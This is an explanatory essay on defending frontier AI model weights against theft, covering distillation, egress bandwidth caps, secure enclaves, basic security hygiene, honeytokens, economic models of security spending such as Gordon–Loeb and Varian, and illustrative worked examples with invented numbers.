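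Some thieves don't need the weights. They can send a model many questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. RAND cites Orca, a model that learned from GPT-4's explanations of its answers. A model trained this way may be worse than the original. A cap on outbound traffic can't prevent distillation without also stopping legitimate use, because the thief collects the model's ordinary output. RAND recommends limiting how much each account can ask and looking for suspicious patterns across accounts.

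Research ideas need a different kind of limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to compartmentalize their knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. The SL5 draft protects research by isolating the whole network, but the bandwidth cap covers only the weight enclaves, and much of the research happens outside them.

### Who pays for the limits?

An enclave would affect researchers' daily work. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside it, so a researcher couldn't change a line of code and immediately see the result on a protected model. Every change would need testing and a signature first.

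Studying a model's internals would be particularly awkward. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Exporting one token's numbers would take about 26 seconds at one megabit per second. Researchers would therefore have to analyze the numbers inside the enclave, using tools the security team had already approved, and export only their conclusions.

Training across several sites is harder still. The sites normally have to exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight, and a full set can be about as large as the weights. Sending a two-terabyte set once would take 185 days at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange gradients once a day on physical drives, but admit that distributed training may prove infeasible under their rules. A developer that can't fit its training run into one facility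 may therefore have to give up either the cap on outbound traffic or the model.

The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies could then avoid most of the friction until their models are valuable enough to justify it, but they would have to pay for suitable buildings and chips much earlier.

### A cap still needs basic hygiene

A cap limits only the connections that pass through it. Suppose engineers install a one-megabit-per-second limit on the enclave's main connection but forget a one-gigabit-per-second link to a backup system. An intruder who can send the weights out over that link needs 4.4 hours instead of 185 days. Engineers with a good inventory would find the link and remove it as part of sound configuration.

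Stray copies cause the same problem, because limits on the enclave don't protect copies outside it. RAND treats centralizing the weights as a prerequisite for many other controls and includes it in SL2, one level before it introduces output caps.

Anyone with access to the right administrator account can change a cap enforced by software. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more data. A hardware limit doesn't depend on those accounts, but someone still has to control who can enter the room and replace the cable.

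Developers can test these limits. RAND recommends placing a program in the protected system to repeatedly try to copy itself and contact the internet, and having a team search by hand for other ways out. These tests can reveal a forgotten connection before an intruder finds it, if they cover every system that holds the weights.

RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for measures that take too long to build. In 2024, it estimated that the most advanced protections, including physical bandwidth limits and isolated networks, could take about five years. A company following this advice would design its enclave while still cleaning up accounts and stray copies, and would rely on the bandwidth limit only once it knew that the limit covered every copy and every connection.

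## How should a limited security budget be divided?

A company that designs a weight enclave while still cleaning up old accounts has to split its engineers between the two jobs. Economists have modeled decisions like this since the early 2000s. Their models can't produce a budget for protecting weights, but they show which facts the right budget depends on.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002) set out the best-known model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company is deciding how much to add to its existing defenses around one set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds today, z the extra spending, and S(z, v) the chance that an attack succeeds afterwards. L is the damage from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The net benefit of the spending is then

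Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. By the same reasoning, the next dollar of a fixed budget should go to whichever measure reduces the expected loss most.

To get a number, Gordon and Loeb need a formula for S, and they try two:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β describe how productive the spending is. With either formula, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. Suppose an attack on a developer is certain, has a 20 percent chance of succeeding and would cost the developer $300 million if it succeeded. The expected loss is $60 million, so the developer should spend at most $22 million more on security.

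The two formulas give very different costs for defending against powerful attackers. Halving the risk costs the same under the first formula whether attacks now succeed 50 or 95 percent of the time, but under the second, halving a 95 percent risk costs about 13.5 times as much as halving a 50 percent risk. A company that relied on the second formula might stop trying to keep states out, and Gordon and Loeb suggest that extremely vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. But they chose these formulas partly for their simplicity, so neither is evidence about what it costs to stop a state.

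### Why weights fit the model badly

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and national assets, so their analysis probably doesn't apply to the most capable AI models. They also assume that a company cares only about its average outcome. A company that would pay extra to avoid a disaster should spend more than they recommend.

Their calculation counts only the company's own loss. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a 2015 extension that includes harm to others and raises the spending ceiling by up to 37 percent of that expected harm. If the theft in the example would also cost the public $3 billion, the expected public harm is $600 million and the ceiling rises from $22 million to about $243 million. A developer that counts only its own losses could therefore spend far too little on security.

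Gordon and Loeb also treat the chance of an attack as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also decides how much to invest. In that model, the Gordon–Loeb result is generally too low, and a company may sensibly spend as much as the entire potential loss, which would be $300 million in the example.

The most important assumption for the dispute about hygiene is diminishing returns. *SECAdvisor* (2023) ties the 37 percent rule to log-convex functions, which means that each further dollar removes the same or a smaller percentage of the remaining risk. The earlier example of a company with ten ways in violates this assumption, because closing the ninth route protected it from a state far more than closing the first. Half an enclave also provides little protection, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they leave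 out such lumpy spending. In these cases a company has to compare whole projects, because the first dollars achieve almost nothing and judging each dollar separately would lead it to stop too early.

### Weakest links and chokepoints

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* builds on 1983 work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Varian examines how the security of a shared system depends on the efforts of the people who maintain it, using city walls as an example.

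| Case | What security depends on | City walls |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ | Everyone adds to the strength of one wall |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂) | Attackers climb the wall at its lowest point |
| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂) | There are several walls, and only the highest matters |

In the weakest-link case, security depends on the person who gains least from it relative to the effort it takes them. If that effort varies from person to person, security also gets worse as more people join. This fairly describes employees' laptops and passwords at a fast-growing AI company. That is a reason to enforce the basics everywhere and to reduce the number of people whose mistakes can expose the weights.

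To steal model weights, a thief has to get in, reach them and take them out. A developer that made removal impossible could tolerate a weak entrance, so the three steps together are closer to the best-shot case than to the weakest-link case. Within each step, however, the alternative routes form a weakest link. This is an argument for concentrating spending on the step with the fewest routes.

A minimum cut is the smallest set of connections that a defender must close to separate the attacker from the target. In an example from *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020), two parallel paths merge into a single connection, and the best plan spends the whole budget on that connection. Defenders who misjudge probabilities shift money to the parallel paths. For model weights, an enclave's exit could be the single connection and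 employees' laptops the parallel paths. But the cut has to cover every way out, including a drive carried in someone's pocket.

Varian also considers an attacker. Each side compares the cost of effort with the value it places on success. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender only has to do enough to keep them away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps coming. Many criminals would probably give up. A state that values a frontier model at billions of dollars probably wouldn't, so a developer can't expect to deter it with a moderate budget.

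### What the measures cost

The clearest published prices are for buildings. Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 facilities on the US government's rules for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure site for handling classified intelligence. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* gives an average cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. At $500, a secure office of 20,000 square feet would cost $10 million, but prices may differ for a data center full of AI chips.

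Running such a facility also requires staff. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present at all times in the areas that can hold protected information. Filling two posts around the clock takes more than eight full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays. The government rules they draw on also require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is lying in the open.

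The Defense Department's contractor security program provides a rough cost for advanced defenses that don't involve special buildings. In its proposed rule, the department estimated that a small organization would pay $2.7 million once, plus $490,000 in recurring engineering costs, to meet the Level 3 requirements, DefenseScoop reported. The estimate excludes decoys and the 110 basic requirements.

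The best public indication of what hygiene costs a frontier developer may be Anthropic's decision to move roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. If all of them spent three months on it, that was about 38 engineer-years. Hygiene also wears out as software ages and employees create new accounts. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, account for this by letting the level of security depreciate:

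Yearly change in security = new investment − ρ × current security

If ρ were 20 percent, a company would have to replace a fifth of its security every year to maintain the same level of protection, so fixing the basics once would not be enough.

The cost of decoy programs is harder to estimate because most of it is staff time, for which no AI developer seems to have published a figure.

### A worked example

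All the numbers in this example are invented. As before, a thief must get in, reach the weights and remove them, and the chance of theft is the product of the chances of success at each step. These chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for an ordinary intruder and 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9 for a state. The company can improve its patching, plant decoys or install a limit on outgoing data. The decoys stop 40 percent of the ordinary intruder's thefts and 25 percent of the state's.

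| New measure | Ordinary intruder | State |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 68.4% |
| Better patching | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 12% | 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 61.2% |
| Decoys | 24% × 0.6 = 14.4% | 68.4% × 0.75 = 51.3% |
| Egress limit | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6% | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 30.4% |

The egress limit does the most against both attackers. Patching helps more than decoys against the ordinary intruder (middle column) but less against the state (right-hand column), because the state usually finds another way in. Advocates and critics of hygiene could therefore each cite part of the table in their favor.

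But hygiene includes more than patching. Suppose the company also segments its network, which halves the intruder's chance of reaching the weights. The state's chance of success falls to 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 30.6 percent. Hygiene now reduces that chance almost as much as the egress limit does, and far more than decoys do. So the former FBI employee who dismissed monitoring and patching could be right about those two measures but wrong about hygiene that includes segmentation.

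Against the state attacker, decoys would need to stop about 11 percent of thefts to match patching alone, and 55 percent to match patching plus segmentation. Stopping 55 percent would be hard against a patient intruder who expects decoys.

The effect of decoys also depends on the company's response. If the company acted in time only half as often, decoys would stop 12.5 percent of the state's thefts instead of 25 percent, and the state's chance of success would be about 60 percent, barely better than with patching.

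### Adding costs to the example

Some measures take more work than others, which the example has ignored so far. The next table adds invented figures for that work, in engineer-weeks, and shows how each measure does on its own against the state.

| Measure | Cost in engineer-weeks | Fall in the state's chance | Fall per engineer-week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys, with responders already in place | 2 | 17.1 points | 8.6 points |
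| Segmentation | 60 | 34.2 points | 0.57 points |
| Egress limit | 100 | 38.0 points | 0.38 points |
| Better patching | 20 | 7.2 points | 0.36 points |
| Decoys, with a new round-the-clock post | 220 | 17.1 points | 0.08 points |

Decoys are the best value of the options in the table if the company already has people to answer alerts. If it has to hire them, decoys are the worst value, because staffing a single post around the clock takes about 218 engineer-weeks a year, though the same people would also handle alerts from the ordinary logs.

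The most powerful measure also isn't always the best use of a budget. With 100 engineer-weeks, the company can implement the egress limit and lower the state's chance to 30.4 percent. If it instead spends 82 weeks on decoys, patching and segmentation, the chance falls to 23 percent. But if the egress limit took only 60 weeks, the company could combine it with decoys and patching in the same 82 weeks and lower the chance to 20.4 percent. A modest error in estimating the work one project requires can therefore change which plan is best.

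The calculation assumes that the measures don't affect one another, which is probably too pessimistic. When an egress limit stretches a theft from hours to weeks, staff have more time to act on an alert. With both decoys and an egress limit, the state's chance of success is 22.8 percent if the decoys still stop a quarter of thefts, and 18.2 percent if the extra time raises that share to 40 percent.

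### Thieves who switch routes

Attackers respond to new defenses. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that after British banks began to require a PIN instead of a signature, fraud in shops declined, while fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not how quickly it would happen.

The same thing could happen to an egress limit. Suppose the state's original 90 percent chance of removing the weights covers both the network and physical drives. With the limit in place, removal over the network succeeds 40 percent of the time. If a thief who fails there can still get a drive out of the building half the time, the total chance of removal is 70 percent, and the theft succeeds 53.2 percent of the time. The limit is then slightly less effective than the decoys, which reduce the theft's success rate to 51.3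 percent. Searching people at the door might protect the weights better than any further work on the network.

*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) studies intruders who can change course whenever an attempt fails. In one example, the intruder can either take a slow route that always works and takes 2.5 units of time, or spend one unit breaking through a gate to reach 20 weak controls. The intruder can try each control once, and each attempt takes a tenth of a unit and has a 10 percent chance of success.

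The intruder has to break the gate only once, and doing so gives them more than twice the reward of the slow route (0.177 versus 0.082, with rewards reduced for delay). Someone who models this as 20 separate routes, each with its own gate, will miss this and conclude that the slow route is best.

A defender can underestimate the risk from 20 old passwords on a research server by assessing each one separately. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of working, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one does. Deleting the passwords or hardening the server would then be worth much more than the separate assessments suggest. Tan and colleagues warn that planning for an attacker who follows a simple rule of thumb can lead to very poor decisions.

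Böhme and Moore show that it can be rational for a company to wait until attackers exploit its weakest link and then fix it, which might save money. In their model, if a moderately uncertain company with 25 possible threats can add defenses later, it starts with nine instead of 12. Attacks then rise from 2.4 to 6.1 percent of rounds, but the return on security spending rises from 31 to 53 percent. Rubinstein, Sundararajan and colleagues (2009) similarly found that reactive security can compete with proactive security, as long as the defender learns from past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest one.

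Waiting is much more dangerous for weights. In Böhme and Moore's worked example, an attack costs the company $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the company can afford to learn from many successful attacks. An AI developer may lose the entire asset in the first one. It can still learn from attempts that fail or that it interrupts early, if it notices them. Logs and decoys therefore have a value that the example leaves out, because an alert about one intruder can show the developer which route to close before the next one arrives.

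### Why the order of starting differs from the order of value

An engineer can plant honeytokens within days, whereas segmentation may take months. Adamo Security, which builds secure facilities (SCIFs), says even the smallest SCIF project rarely gets from bidding to move-in within six months. Its competitor Bryan Construction advertises entitlement, design and construction in as little as four to six months, compared with a process of 18 to 24 months. Both companies sell these projects. Neither figure includes the years chipmakers need to develop new security features.

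A company that ranks its projects by value and works down the list will start the slow ones too late. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the basics take two years, an enclave with an egress limit takes three, and a state runs one campaign a year. Each campaign has a 68.4 percent chance of success before any improvement, 30.6 percent with good basics, and 13.6 percent with good basics and the egress limit. The table shows the expected loss over six years as a multiple of the weights' value in the first year.

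| Plan | Basics ready after | Limit ready after | Loss if the weights' value stays constant | Loss if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the basics, then start the enclave | 2 years | 5 years | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| Do both at once, which slows the basics | 3 years | 3 years | 2.5 | 12.4 |
| Do both at once without slowing the basics | 2 years | 3 years | 2.1 | 10.9 |

Starting the enclave early isn't worthwhile if it delays the basics by a year and the weights' value stays the same, because the company spends that year almost unprotected. If each year's model is worth twice as much as the last, the early start reduces the expected loss by about a sixth even with the delay. If different people do the two jobs, an early start is better in both cases. The architects and chip negotiators who work on the enclave rarely patch servers, so a developer can probably avoid much of the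 delay.

Long lead times are a reason to spend early on enclaves and chips, but not on decoys, which can be set up quickly. Still, a company that postpones honeytokens for a year loses a year in which they might have caught someone.

### Sequences for weak basics

Consider a developer that still has forgotten servers, shared passwords and logs that nobody reads. Someone who puts hygiene first and someone who wants deception and diversity early might defend these plans:

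| When | Hygiene first | Deception and diversity early |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Give someone authority to cut off accounts at night, and list all machines, accounts and copies of the weights | Do the same, and plant honeytokens wherever the list turns up stored passwords |
| First half-year | Require hardware keys, remove standing access, and patch devices that face the internet | Do the same, and begin designing the enclave with encryptors from two suppliers |
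| First two years | Segment the network and collect logs centrally | Do the same, and put a network decoy in each new segment |
| Afterwards | Plant honeytokens and design the enclave | Finish the enclave and install the egress limit |

The plans consist mostly of the same work. Planting honeytokens early takes a few days and may help catch an intruder during the two years when basic security is still poor. The earlier objections about distraction and unanswered alerts apply more to the network decoys than to the honeytokens.

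The bigger difference is when to begin the enclave. The hygiene plan leaves it until the end, which makes sense if the developer's main worry is criminals. With patching and segmentation, the ordinary intruder in the worked example succeeds 6 percent of the time, but the state still succeeds in nearly a third of its campaigns. A developer that expects a state to target it therefore has reason to begin the enclave sooner.

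### Sequences for strong basics

A developer with a complete inventory, fast patching, little standing access and a team on call at night faces a different choice.

| Priority | Hygiene first | Deception and diversity early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close the last gaps, such as unmonitored network devices and suppliers' access | Place honeytokens and fake weights along the likely routes, and suspend any account that touches them |
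| 2 | Build the enclave and install the egress limit | Do the same, with two products in series at its boundary |
| 3 | Hire outside teams to look for ways around the limit | Do the same, and have the teams look for the decoys too |
| 4 | Add a few honeytokens | Build a full decoy environment and assign analysts to it |

The case for honeytokens is strong because the developer already pays the people who would respond to the alerts. An advocate of hygiene could adopt them at once without changing the rest of the plan. Closing the last gaps in hygiene is just as urgent, because the final few fixes can achieve the most against a state attacker.

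The full decoy environment would compete directly with basic hygiene for money, because it needs analysts who could otherwise search for forgotten connections or test the egress limit. A developer that mainly fears criminals could reasonably leave it out. One that expects an attack by a state might still assign its analysts to the enclave first, since a theft there cannot be undone, and build the decoy environment only if it can hire more.
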